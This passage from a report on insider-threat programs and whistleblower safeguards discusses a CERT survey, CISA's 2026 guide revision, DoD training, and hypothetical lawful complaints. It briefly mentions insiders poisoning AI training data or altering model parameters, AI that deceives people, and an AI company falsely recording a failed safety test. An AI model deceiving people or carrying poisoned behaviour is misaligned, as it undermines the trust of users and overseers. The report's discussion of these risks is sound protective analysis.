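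On the survey's five-point scale, an organization that scored one point higher on support scored 1.04 points lower on misconduct, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.41 to 2.71. For fairness, the drop was 0.35 points, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.78. Moore and colleagues were somewhat surprised that fairness had the weaker link. The two intervals overlap, though, so the survey doesn't firmly establish that support matters more.

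Both associations were statistically significant, but they don't prove that supporting employees reduces misconduct. The same person supplied both ratings, and someone who thinks well of an employer may rate everything generously. Theft could also be the cause, if it leads to searches and suspicion that leave employees feeling unsupported. A third factor, such as layoffs, could produce both resentment and theft. Only about five respondents answered every question, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. They said their sample didn't allow them to generalize to other organizations or show causation.

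They also described a better study design, which would match employees who had committed theft or sabotage with similar colleagues who had not, and compare how supported each group felt. An employer could test the remedy itself by improving supervision in some randomly chosen offices before others and counting incidents in both. Serious incidents are so rare that the trial would need many offices or many years.

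A simulation in the same report shows how rare insider incidents might be. It models an organization of about 1,000 people, roughly 150 of them disgruntled, and assumes that 0.2 percent of the disgruntled employees start to do harm each year, which produces about six incidents in 20 years. The number halves if employees become dissatisfied 50 percent more slowly and recover 50 percent faster. This improvement follows from the assumptions, so it is not further evidence for the remedy. But the same assumptions imply that 499 of every 500 disgruntled employees do no harm in a given year, so disgruntlement is a poor warning sign.

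*Balancing Organizational Incentives to Counter Insider Threat* (2018) suggested that a balanced program could become "an advocate for the workforce". *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* presents positive deterrence as a complement to rules and monitoring. The most useful part for whistleblowers may be the 2016 survey's idea of fair procedure, which includes accurate information, a chance to be heard and a way to appeal. The survey measured theft and sabotage, so it can't show whether employees who feel supported leak less to the press or report wrongdoing more often. Managers could also misuse the approach by treating all criticism as a sign of disloyalty.

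### What current guidance tells staff

On September 9, 2026, CISA published the first revision of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* since 2020. Any organization can use the guide, so it may influence companies that no federal rule covers. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* and *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (Edwards, 2026) list changes covering remote work, AI, access control, visitor screening and "adverse employee separations" (involuntary or hostile departures). Neither lists a new safeguard for whistleblowers.

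Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) describes a guide that recommends a governance group including legal, privacy, security, personnel and computer specialists. A lawyer in that group could check whether a suspicious act is part of a complaint, but only if the organization makes this part of the lawyer's job. The guide also advises organizations to remove a departing employee's access according to risk and to recover equipment. These steps are sensible, but they can separate a dismissed whistleblower from the evidence. An employer could avoid this by having a neutral office preserve the person's files before anyone erases the laptop.

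Accounts of the AI material differ. Security Today reports warnings about insiders who could poison training data or alter a model's parameters, which would concern AI developers directly. SecureWorld and Infosecurity Magazine say the new material covers only AI that manipulates or deceives people.

The Defense Department's training has a similar gap. DCSA's May 2026 letter lists what contractors must teach, including training in privacy and civil liberties for the people who run the program, but never mentions whistleblowers. The awareness course from the Center for Development of Security Excellence opens with three insiders whose coworkers noticed suspicious behavior and said little, and it calls coworkers the "first line of defense". After this part of the course, an employee could be better prepared to report a colleague than to recognize a lawful complaint.

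Other official material is more balanced. The course list in ODNI's *Enterprise Threat Mitigation Training* includes "Maximizing Organizational Trust", and DCSA offers an aid on organizational justice, so ideas like CERT's are already part of official training. *DCSA leader reminds DOD, Industry to prevent inadvertent unauthorized disclosures* (Joyce, 2022) opens with the question of how such disclosures differ from whistleblowing. In remarks carried by DVIDS, the military's media service, Nelson, a Pentagon official responsible for preventing leaks, warned staff about their lifelong duty to protect information and then told them that they could use whistleblower law to report violations. Yearly training can cover both in the same way.

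Graduate School USA says its *Insider Threat Awareness Course* teaches the distinction and that most ready-made training skips it. The school is a seller describing its competitors, but the DCSA letter is consistent with its claim. It would help to add a training scenario in which a colleague printing contract files says they are for the inspector general, so that employees learn which facts would justify a report.

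### A lawful complaint under these safeguards

In the earlier example, a contracts officer at an intelligence agency suspects that the agency paid twice for a classified radar. Under narrow access, the officer can't open the other division's contract files. But the officer has seen one suspicious invoice and sends its number to the inspector general over the classified network. The inspector general's staff retrieve the remaining records, so the officer doesn't print 200 pages and trigger an alert.

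If the officer already has access and searches the files first, the unusual searches may still produce an alert. The analyst sees file names and destinations but not the text of the draft complaint. All the files concern one contract, and nothing has left the network, so the analyst closes the case. A filter hides the email to the congressional aide because the address is on the published list. The analyst would have needed approval from another agency's inspector general to read the officer's messages.

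The safeguards don't excuse an officer who takes classified pages home. Security staff recover the pages, and the officer faces the usual penalty for mishandling them. The inspector general still investigates the double payment and tells the officer the result.

Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company finds that managers recorded a failed test as a pass before releasing a model. The test logs contain prompts that produce dangerous biological instructions. Copying the logs to a personal laptop would rightly trigger an alert. The researcher instead sends the board's safety committee the model's name, the test date and a hash of the logs. If the committee does nothing, the researcher sends the same message to an outside evaluator on the company's list, who reads the logs on a secure machine.

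The company can add an evaluator to its list because no classification law prevents it, whereas the agency can't authorize disclosure of the radar files to someone without a clearance. But the company has no inspector general, so it must find an outside reviewer, and a law firm that depends on its fees may hesitate to stop an inquiry. Several developers could share the cost of one reviewer, making it less dependent on any one of them.

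A company can also withdraw a voluntary safeguard when it becomes inconvenient. It could make withdrawal harder by writing the list and the review into employment contracts, so that a researcher who lost a job for using them could sue.
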